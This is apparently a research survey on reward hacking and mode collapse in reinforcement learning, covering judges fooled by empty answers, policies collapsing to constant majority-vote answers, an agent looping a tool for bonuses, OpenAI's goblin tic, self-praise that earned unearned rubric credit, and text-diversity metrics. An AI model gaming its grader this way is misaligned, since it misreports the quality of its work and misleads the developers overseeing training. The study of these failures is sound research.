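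One verifier, xVerify-3B, held up under training. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and it accepted empty symbols only 0.2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's grades by more than 0.004. That is stronger evidence than a low acceptance rate on a fixed list, because the policy had a whole training run to find a weakness.

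The two papers seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. Huang and colleagues fooled it with empty symbols only 0.4% of the time, while in Zhao and colleagues' tests it accepted a bare colon on 49% to 91% of questions. The prompts may account for this. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues used a basic prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Zhao and colleagues had found that leaving out the question alone eliminated most of the errors in mathematics. An acceptance rate therefore applies only to the combination of judge and prompt that was tested.

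### Why a majority vote rewards a constant answer

Some researchers train without reference answers and instead reward outputs that match the policy's own most common answer, hoping that this answer is usually right.

Let p(a|x) be the probability that the policy's final answer to question x is a. With enough samples, the majority answer is the one with the highest probability, and a response earns 1 whenever it gives that answer. The average reward is then

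R(x) = maxₐ p(a|x)

This expression doesn't include the correct answer. Suppose a policy splits its answers to a hard question 50%, 30% and 20% among three candidates. It earns 0.5 even if its most common answer is correct, while a policy that always answers "0" earns 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives this example, answering "0" to every mathematics problem, as a way to exploit a majority vote.

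A constant answer is one of several policies that maximize a reward for agreement. A perfect solver also earns 1 on every question, and so does a policy that gives a different wrong answer to each question, as long as its answer to a given question never varies. Since agreement alone doesn't favor the constant answer over these, training probably arrives at it because it is easier to learn. A policy can learn to say "0" without learning anything about the questions, and learning to say it for one question makes the policy more likely to say it for others.

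Once the policy settles on a fixed answer or action, identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, so only a KL penalty, if the run has one, pulls it back.

### Collapse under majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using 32 responses per question and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. As their gold check, they measured accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. Accuracy rose at first, peaking at roughly double the starting model's on each of three training sets, and the early gains were close to those from training on the correct answers.

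On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at the same moment. A policy trained on the correct answers kept improving past that point.

Shafayat and colleagues then read the outputs and found that, after the collapse, each response was a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Only the final answer counts in the vote, so the reward did not depend on whether the preceding text made sense. Someone who measured only the variety of the whole text could have mistaken this policy for a very diverse one.

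The same collapse can happen outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. They had kept only questions that the starting model answered correctly some of the time, but not always, so impossible questions don't explain the failure. A smaller Qwen model with extra mathematical pre-training improved under the same reward in both science and mathematics. Rahman and colleagues conclude that what a model has learned before reinforcement learning largely determines whether it can learn from such a weak signal.

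Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, counted the distinct final answers in each training batch. The count fell quickly as accuracy collapsed, until the policy gave the same answer throughout a batch and then from one batch to the next. They attribute this to the direct link between the vote and the answer tokens, which lets the policy raise its reward by making a popular answer more probable without changing the reasoning that leads to it.

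Their remedy leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. Training then stayed stable on three models from the Qwen and Llama families. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint under majority vote and 43.9% for training on correct answers.

The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of samples that gave the same answer, so the masking may not be solely responsible for the result. The change makes the exploit harder to reach, but the incentive remains because a constant answer still earns the maximum reward.

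### The case for majority vote

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for the early success despite such an obvious flaw in the reward. They argue that a wrong vote on one question does little harm because training adds up the updates from a whole batch before changing the parameters. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, they found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question.

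Errors do the most damage when they push the parameters in the same direction. Suppose 100 questions in a batch have the wrong majority answer, and each pushes the parameters off course by the same distance. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and their sum is only about 10 times as long as a single push, compared with 100 times if they all point the same way. The updates from correct answers do share a direction, so in a large batch they far outweigh errors that don't.

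To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses and calculated the update that each kind of reward would produce. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Even two updates based on correct answers don't match perfectly if they come from different questions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, two such updates had a cosine of 0.606. A majority-vote update and a correct-answer update had a cosine of 0.600, which is practically the same. After a correction for the noise from sampling questions, the estimates for five models lay between 0.997 and 1.013. (An estimate can exceed 1 through sampling error.)

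The first training batch had 76 usable questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. They could also flip up to 30% of the correct-answer rewards at random without changing the direction of the update. When they flipped the same share using one rule for every question, based on response length, the update no longer kept its direction.

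This supports the claim that majority vote often tracks a verified reward, but the constant answer is still an exploit. A policy that starts answering "0" to many questions makes the same error on all of them, and errors of that kind don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local. It held at each checkpoint they examined, yet the run trained on correct answers still ended ahead. They expect majority vote to fail when errors are shared, as with a common misconception, or when a policy returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate.

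Repeated questions could explain one of Shafayat and colleagues' collapses, which came after more than two passes through a training set, but not the decline on DAPO. At the standard 16 questions per step, accuracy on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the run had gone through the set once.

The small batch may have contributed. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction starts to dominate only above roughly 37 to 50 questions per batch. This explanation is a guess, because the threshold may differ for Shafayat and colleagues' model and some errors also cancel over successive steps. An experiment with larger batches could test it.

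### An agent that reviewed an empty slide deck

In *Learning to Present*, the collapsed policy repeated an action. The agent received a brief for a business presentation and had up to 35 turns to call any of 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, drafting an outline and creating a slide. The reward for each turn was the change in the deck's quality score plus a small adjustment: 0.01 for a successful call, −0.02 for a failed one, and 0.1 for successfully finishing the deck. One tool, `review_deck`, reports on the state of the deck, and calling it always counts as a success, even if the deck is empty.

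At training step 300, the agent took two useful actions, then called `review_deck` on the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns, produced no slides, and received a quality score of zero. Its total reward of 0.35 came entirely from a faulty bonus of 0.01 per successful call, which makes the diagnosis unusually direct.

The agent could have earned more of that reward by building a good deck than by repeating the loop. At step 200 its decks had an average quality of 0.724. The changes in quality over an episode add up to the final score, so a deck of that quality would have earned about twice as much as the loop before any bonuses. This differs from majority vote, where nothing scores higher than a constant answer.

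The loop was at least safe, because a review could not fail. The training reward subtracted 2 points for output that the environment couldn't read as a tool call and 1 point for a call that failed. GRPO made this safety more attractive because it compared only two responses at a time. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are. A pointless review that beat a botched slide was therefore reinforced as strongly as an excellent slide that beat a mediocre one.

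The average training reward rose from −0.95 in the first 50 steps to −0.59 in steps 200 to 249, and eventually to around −0.1. Between steps 200 and 300, the share of briefs the agent completed fell from 95.8% to zero while the reward kept rising.

Rewards still varied a good deal around step 300, which the researchers also misread at first as a sign of healthy diversity in the agent's behaviour. When they ran the agent, they found that the variation came from leftover habits of the starting model. The highest rewards at that stage were exactly zero, and they came from successful reviews that had changed nothing, not from successful slides. Varying rewards show only that the policy's actions earn different amounts, which can happen with just a mixture of failed tool calls and pointless successful ones.

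The paper attributes the collapse to the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the groups of two. It doesn't repeat the run with any one of these changed, so it is unknown which change would have prevented the collapse. A KL penalty might have delayed the loop without removing its cause.

### What became uniform and which curves moved

| Source of the reward | What became uniform | What still varied | What moved during training |
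|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a reference answer | Nearly the whole response | A few alternative openers | Length fell below 30 tokens and KL surged |
| Rules plus a fine-tuned verifier | The lack of any real answer | Form, from one symbol to long gibberish | Training reward jumped and GPT-4o's grades later fell |
| Majority vote | The final answer | The nearly random text before it | Reward and KL jumped, while accuracy and the number of distinct answers fell |
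| Bonus for a successful tool call | The action | At step 300, the first two actions | Reward rose gradually, and its spread narrowed only later |

The outputs became uniform in the part that determined the reward. The majority vote compared final answers, and those became identical while the text around them became incoherent. The tool bonus depended on whether a call succeeded, and the agent converged on a call that always succeeded. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' run scored the whole response, and nearly all of it became a template. This suggests checking for repetition first in whatever the grader scores, because a measure averaged over the full text can miss a constant answer when the rest is noise.

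The fine-tuned verifier fits this pattern only loosely. A bracket and a page of gibberish both fail to answer the question, but they have no wording in common, so a search for a recurring phrase might catch the first and miss the second.

No single training curve identified all four exploits. Response length collapsed when the policy found a short opener, but length may not reveal gibberish, which can be as long as a real solution. KL divergence surged in two cases, but the slide-making run had no reference model loaded to measure it against. Training reward also rises in successful runs. A sudden jump in reward after hundreds of steady steps, as with the fine-tuned verifier and the majority vote, is more suspicious than a gradual rise, but the slide agent's reward never jumped this way.

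Most of these policies were useful before they collapsed. The slide agent went from its best checkpoint to complete failure within 100 steps, and the majority-vote policies made real improvements for hundreds of steps first. A developer who checked for templates only once, early in the run, would have found nothing wrong. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the number of distinct answers fell at the same time as accuracy, so tracking it could have revealed the collapse without any correct answers to compare against, though probably not much before accuracy had dropped.

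## When is a recurring style or phrase evidence that a grader is being exploited?

A policy can pick up a rewarded habit, such as a favourite word, a compliment to itself or three extra paragraphs, while still answering the question. This is harder to diagnose than an output that is only a bracket, because the answer still has value and users may even like the habit in small amounts. Useful evidence comes from testing whether the grader scores the same work higher when the habit is present, and whether the work gets worse as the habit spreads.

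### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a reward. Staff first saw it in November 2025, when complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led them to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern had not shown up as a falling test score or an odd training curve.

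OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures even more often. This time the mentions clustered among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

That concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible. The personality's instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and a model following them might mention goblins without being rewarded for it. OpenAI accepts that the instructions explain part of the effect. But goblins also seemed to become more common from one release to the next, so staff suspected the training behind the personality.

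OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Within each task, it compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither word, and checked which reward signals scored the first group higher. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

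Comparing outputs from the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, invite both goblins and a playful style. But even on the same task, an answer with a goblin may be livelier throughout, and the reward may have responded to that. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured the creature outputs, and a reward with no preference would favour them in roughly half. OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was or how many datasets it audited.

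The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in outputs without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. It concludes that the habit transferred, and it describes a loop that could have strengthened it. In this loop, outputs containing the rewarded tic went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so the model became more likely to produce the tic again. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. A wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a raw count of creatures would have overstated the problem.

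OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

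The fall in March followed from withdrawing the prompt, so it doesn't test whether the reward was the cause. Training a model without either the reward or the contaminated data would test this, but OpenAI reports no such result. The same-task comparison remains the best evidence that the reward was the cause.

### An exploit or an unintended taste?

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it doesn't call the resulting goblins reward hacking. Whether they were depends on whether they improved the answers for readers. If the goblins added nothing to a Nerdy answer, the extra reward was undeserved and the policy was exploiting a small error in the reward. If users who chose the Nerdy personality enjoyed them, each answer may have deserved its score, and the harm came from repetition. That would be mode collapse without exploitation.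 OpenAI published no comparison of answer quality with and without the creatures, so the question remains open.

The Nerdy reward didn't apply to goblins outside the Nerdy condition. They were a side effect of training, and a developer who looked only at conversations outside that condition wouldn't find the reward that led to them.

Formal definitions of reward hacking also disagree about such cases. *CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics during training, says that hacking occurs when a response scores high but its true quality is substantially lower than that of a reference response with a similar score. A good answer with one goblin in it would pass. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define hacking over the course of a training run. They write the score from an LLM judge as

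J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + noise

where r_true is the real quality of response y to prompt x, and B is the contribution of the judge's biases. Hacking occurs while the average of B is rising and the average of r_true is flat or falling. By this test, a harmless tic counts as hacking once the policy has stopped improving, but not while it is still getting better at the task.

A grader can also measure the wrong target correctly. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a sentiment-trained policy that steered every story towards a wedding party. Rating weddings as very positive is accurate, but positive sentiment is a poor measure of how a story should continue. Most of the transitions were reasonable, so someone who read a single story might have noticed only a happy ending.

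Janus, the post's author, contrasts this with text-davinci-002, which gave different stock answers to different kinds of prompt. The wedding parties appeared from any starting point, at least among the fiction prompts that OpenAI tried. Janus suggests that separate templates may merge into one as optimisation continues. One anecdote can't establish that, but it fits the earlier argument that a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt leads to the same template for every prompt.

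The label affects the remedy. A more accurate grader should help if the current one misjudges responses, but if the problem is an unintended preference, a more accurate grader may apply that preference more consistently. For example, a better judge of nerdiness might reward mentions of goblins just as much. *CARE* makes a similar distinction for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. A criterion with a loophole needs rewriting, while a rubric that doesn't cover some new behaviour needs an extra constraint.

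### Planting a taste in a judge

Researchers rarely know which biases a real judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added one themselves. In their setup, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the response contains a chosen mannerism. The four mannerisms were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a set layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, rewarding one mannerism in each of eight runs. They measured quality by the first judge's score, although that judge is itself a language model.

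In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the quality score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the planted bonus was for blessings in instruction-following and for the set layout in health answers, and the policy never adopted either mannerism. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

They also measured how each mannerism related to success before it spread. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the mannerism in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the mannerism was more common in successful responses.

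| Task | Planted mannerism | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which it took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the mannerisms that accompanied good work spread first, probably because training on the task also reinforces them, making them common enough for the bonus to act on. There were only six runs, but this pattern makes exploits harder to spot by eye, because the habits that spread earliest already look like part of a good answer.

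A style that spreads slowly can still be a sign of exploitation. The set layout spread much more slowly than the other mannerisms, apparently because it was hard to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for each of the others. Its prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the models on separate benchmarks to measure how much the habits hurt performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised that to 47.4. The models that had learned favoured words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that had learned self-praise fell to 36.1. A developer who compared the favoured-words and blessings models only with the starting model would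 conclude that training had worked, because the lost performance shows up only in comparison with a run that lacked the bias.

The damage was plainer in instruction-following, where all three affected models ended below the starting model's 31.7 on IFBench. The self-praising model did worst, at 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, it scored 10.5, against 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same mannerisms. If so, a second LLM judge is a weak gold-standard check on style unless there is reason to think its biases are different.

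### Self-praise without a planted bias

Policies also learn to praise their own output when nobody has deliberately added a reward for it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes writing models trained on human preferences that add long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't, which the paper calls over-explanation. Jia, Yang and colleagues then trained with a reward model that compares two pieces of writing instead of scoring each separately, and they report that this made the policy more resistant to such habits.

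Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much undeserved credit self-praise can earn in *OPD Before RL*. They prepared student models for reinforcement learning on science questions in two ways, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the first, the student imitated complete answers written by the teacher, which was told to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. In the second, the student wrote its own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Qwen3-32B then judged the students' answers during reinforcement learning.

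The students that had imitated complete answers increasingly described their own responses as correct, well structured or long enough. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of their responses, compared with 1.7% for the other method. Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, this time instructing it to give no credit for claims alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the students that had imitated complete answers, but only from 0.894 to 0.889 for the other method.

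Only flagged responses were regraded, so each of them lost about 0.57 on average in the first method. The judge and the rubric stayed the same, so the drop is hard to attribute to a difference in taste between two judges. The stricter instruction may have removed some deserved credit, but the examples suggest that much of the original credit was unearned. One task asked for a derivation of a formula in statistical physics. One response described a derivation, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and said that it met the rubric's criteria. It received full marks. The other method's response wrote out explicit formulas and received 0.648.

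By then, self-praise had gone from a mannerism to a substitute for the answer. The teacher's instructions may have encouraged this, because a teacher told to maximise its score might include claims of compliance for the student to copy. When Wang, Shi and colleagues dropped that instruction in a separate run, the policy learned to write outlines of answers, which earned credit without supplying the content. A phrase search for boasting could easily miss these outlines.

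*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports on models trained to reply like a person in conversation, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge. The models learned to write far too much, reaffirm details that nobody had questioned and ask needless clarifying questions. Some put several possible replies in parentheses. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All these tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was not used in training. That suggests they exploited a weakness in the small judge, though the difference could also arise if the two judges score replies by different standards.

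### Longer answers and rubrics

Length is difficult to interpret because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. Rubrics make the problem worse because a model might gain points by adding one more relevant fact but rarely loses any by adding an irrelevant one. For example, Wang, Shi and colleagues show part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. It gives 10 points for saying that the pH of pure water isn't always 7, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature at which it was measured.

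*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the judge's errors from those of the rubric itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, then gave its responses to three stronger judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To measure the training judge's errors, they calculated the share of its newly credited criteria at each checkpoint that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

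The three strong judges then compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. A weak judge can't explain the reversal, because the judges and the two models were the same in both comparisons.

On seven-point scales, the trained policy's scores rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the rubrics' content. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for things a response should include, and only 8.6% was for correctness checks or things it should avoid. During training, the policy's answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

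The rubric-free judges may prefer short answers, but false claims aren't a matter of style. This looks like exploitation of a gap in the rubric. A more accurate judge reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The link between the rubric's contents and the longer answers is still only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once.

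Extra length can also be justified. On science questions, the models that Wang, Shi and colleagues trained with their second method scored higher than GPT-5 while writing longer answers. In the responses the researchers inspected, the extra text included intermediate steps, stated assumptions and checks of units. These answers can't be distinguished from the padded ones on a graph of response length alone.

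### Repetition and stray symbols in stories

In fiction, the evidence that a repetitive style comes from exploitation is weaker than the term "exploitation" implies. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained Qwen3-4B to write stories using either a fixed rubric or its own method, which adds criteria one at a time and rewards a story for beating others written for the same prompt. Repetition rose with the fixed rubric and fell below its starting level with the new method. Some stories also acquired stray symbols. In one, a sentence about how long a character had covered small-town oddities contained a run of underscores and punctuation in place of the length of time.

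The reward from the fixed rubric became misleading, climbing almost to its maximum while the policy's win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement. Yet the policy's stories were no worse overall, even though repetition had risen by 18%. They beat the starting model's stories 57.5% of the time on the benchmark FictionBench, and three LLM judges on another benchmark also preferred them, by margins from slight to clear.

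Showing that the repetition itself earned undeserved reward would require comparing the scores of more and less repetitive stories written for the same prompt, much as OpenAI did with goblins. The paper reports no such comparison for repetition or for the stray symbols. The judge may have rewarded the symbols, or it may have just failed to penalize them, in which case a random defect could persist without raising the score.

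Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, but they didn't rate stories from the policy trained on the fixed rubric. Their ratings therefore can't establish whether that policy, which was more repetitive than the new method's, also wrote worse stories.

In another experiment in the paper, separate models each trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Their win rate on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Rewarding plot alone could therefore make stories worse overall, even if the judge assessed every plot correctly.

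### One look for every picture

Reward training can narrow the style of generated images as well as text. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX, a model that generates images from written prompts. The grader was HPS-v2.1, a reward model that scores how well an image matches its prompt but also tends to give higher scores to smooth, glossy images. The researchers call the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse" and class it as a form of reward hacking.

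The measurement used 3,200 prompts written to ask for particular kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts or lighting. The table compares FLUX before and after training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward (HPS-v2.1) | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Face score (lower means more distinct faces) | 0.280 | 0.391 |
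| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 |
| Variety of photographic tone | 0.408 | 0.168 |
| Accuracy in following prompts (GenEval) | 0.663 | 0.517 |
| Predicted aesthetic quality | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| ImageReward, another preference model | 1.670 | 1.703 |

The policy drew nearly identical faces for different people and used its usual look even when the prompt specified black and white. Many individual pictures therefore failed to match explicit instructions, which is more than a loss of variety among equally good pictures. The drops in prompt-following and aesthetic quality also support the diagnosis of exploitation. ImageReward rose slightly, so a developer who used it as the only outside check would have seen no sign of a problem.

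The grader, HPS-v2.1, gave the same glossy picture a lower reward when Chen and colleagues added the word "realistic" to the prompt. It evidently detected the glossiness but penalized it only when the prompt made it relevant. They then built an automatically learned correction of this kind into the reward. The policy trained with it reached 0.343 on the original HPS-v2.1 score, with a style coverage of 0.253, higher than FLUX had before training. Flow-GRPO with a second reward for matching the prompt also reached 0.343, but its style coverage was only 0.133, so the narrow look wasn't necessary for a high score from this grader.

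*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a FLUX model against two different graders, and the reward rose in both cases. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnatural dark style. With HPSv2, they became severely over-saturated, and their quality began to collapse at around step 160. Because the same model developed a different style under each grader, the two results together are stronger evidence that the graders caused the styles than either result would be alone.

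## How is diversity measured, and what does each measure miss?

Diversity measures differ in what they count as a repeat, which may be a token, a phrase, a grammatical pattern, a meaning or a final answer. They also differ in whether they compare responses to one prompt or to many. One measure can therefore rise while another falls on the same text.

Two invented sets of replies to "What should I cook tonight?" illustrate the problem.

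| Same dish, different wording | Same wording, different dish |
|---|---|
| Make lentil soup tonight | Try lentil soup tonight |
| Lentil soup sounds good | Try mushroom risotto tonight |
| Consider cooking lentil soup | Try chicken curry tonight |
| Why not lentil soup | Try vegetable chilli tonight |

A hungry user would find more variety in the right-hand column, but a developer looking for a stock phrase would be more suspicious of it, because all four replies there fit the template "Try … tonight".

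### Token entropy

At position t in a response, the policy's uncertainty about the next token is

Hₜ = −Σ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) log₂ π(v | x, y₍<t₎)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, x is the prompt and y₍<t₎ is the response so far. Token entropy is the average of Hₜ over positions and responses. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The measure is cheap during training because the policy computes these probabilities anyway, but nobody can calculate it from the text alone.

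Averaging entropy over tokens can hide a collapse in the choice that matters. Suppose a policy picks one of four dishes with equal probability, using one token of a 200-token reply. That choice contributes 2 bits of entropy, or 0.01 bits per token when averaged over the reply. If every other token contributes 0.5 bits and the policy starts always picking lentil soup, the average falls only from about 0.51 to 0.50 bits per token.

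Token entropy also ignores meaning. It stays high if the policy keeps recommending the same soup in different words, and it would have been high for the nearly random text that Shafayat and colleagues' policy wrote before giving its constant answer.

### Repeated words

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Each column above has 16 words, 10 of them different if capitals are ignored, so distinct-1 is 10/16, or 0.625, for both. Each column also has 12 two-word sequences. On the left, "lentil soup" appears four times, leaving nine different sequences and a distinct-2 of 0.75. On the right, all 12 are different, so distinct-2 is 1. The dish between "Try" and "tonight" changes each time, so no two-word sequence repeats and distinct-2 doesn't detect the template.

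Distinct-n tends to fall as text gets longer, because common words recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a version that adjusts for this:

EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws if all V items were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, 100,000 draws should produce about 43,200 different items. In real text, some words are much more common than others, so the adjustment is only partial.

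Self-BLEU compares whole responses using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference. It scores each response with the others as references and averages the results, so a higher score means less diversity. The standard formula multiplies the overlaps at the four lengths, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. Both dinner columns therefore score zero, although many implementations add a small correction to avoid exact zeros.

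A related measure, self-repetition, counts how many other responses contain each four-word sequence in a response. If a response has k such sequences and the i-th appears in Nᵢ other responses, its score is

log(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ + 1)

This works well for a stock sentence repeated word for word, such as a closing offer of further help. It too gives both dinner columns a score of zero.

To calculate the compression ratio, a researcher joins all the responses into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. File compressors save space by storing repeated strings only once, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Gzip searches for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so the order of the responses can affect the ratio in a large file.

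*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared these measures on news summaries from six language models. The compression ratio correlated strongly or moderately with most of the other word-based scores, so reporting several of them may repeat the same evidence. The paper recommends reporting the compression ratio with self-BLEU and self-repetition, which overlap with it less, and always stating the length of the text. Compression is also faster. The paper estimated that scores based on comparing pairs of texts would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

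Some papers invert the compression ratio. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size and reports 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. On that scale the machine text is less repetitive, but a reader used to the other definition would conclude the opposite. *SPA* (2026) also treats low values as a sign of repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes the ratio one way in words and the other way in its formula.

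### Repeated grammar

Replacing each word with its part of speech reveals the template that distinct-2 missed. Every reply in the right-hand column is a verb followed by three nouns, since taggers usually label "tonight" as a noun. No two replies in the left-hand column have the same sequence.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection. They use sequences of four to eight tags and keep the 100 most frequent. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same tag sequence, though they share only the word "a".

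The two main figures reported are the template rate, which is the share of texts that contain at least one template, and templates per token. Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words, which makes long and short texts easier to compare.

The template rate needs a comparison because every language reuses its grammar, and the method always selects the most common sequences in whatever collection it is given. The open model OLMo-7B produced a six-tag template in 82.6% of its continuations of ordinary web text and in 99.1% of its responses to instructions for textbooks, stories and blog posts. Templates per token differed less, at 0.012 for the web text continuations and 0.014 for the responses to instructions. A template rate near 100% can also rise very little if outputs collapse further.

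Part-of-speech tags don't show whether replies differ in content or where their templates came from. Replies with identical grammar can recommend different dishes. Shaib and colleagues also found about three quarters of the models' templates in a sample of pre-training data, so those templates existed before any reward could have shaped them.

### Similar meanings

To compare meanings, researchers usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate network trained to give similar texts similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For K responses, embedding diversity is

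D = 1 − average cosine over all pairs

Suppose the pairs of responses on the left of the dinner table have a cosine similarity of 0.9, because they all recommend lentil soup, and those on the right have a similarity of 0.5. Embedding diversity is one minus the similarity, so it is 0.1 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

The Vendi score expresses the same information as an effective number of different responses. It starts from the K-by-K table of cosines, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which show how the similarity is spread over independent directions. The score is

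VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

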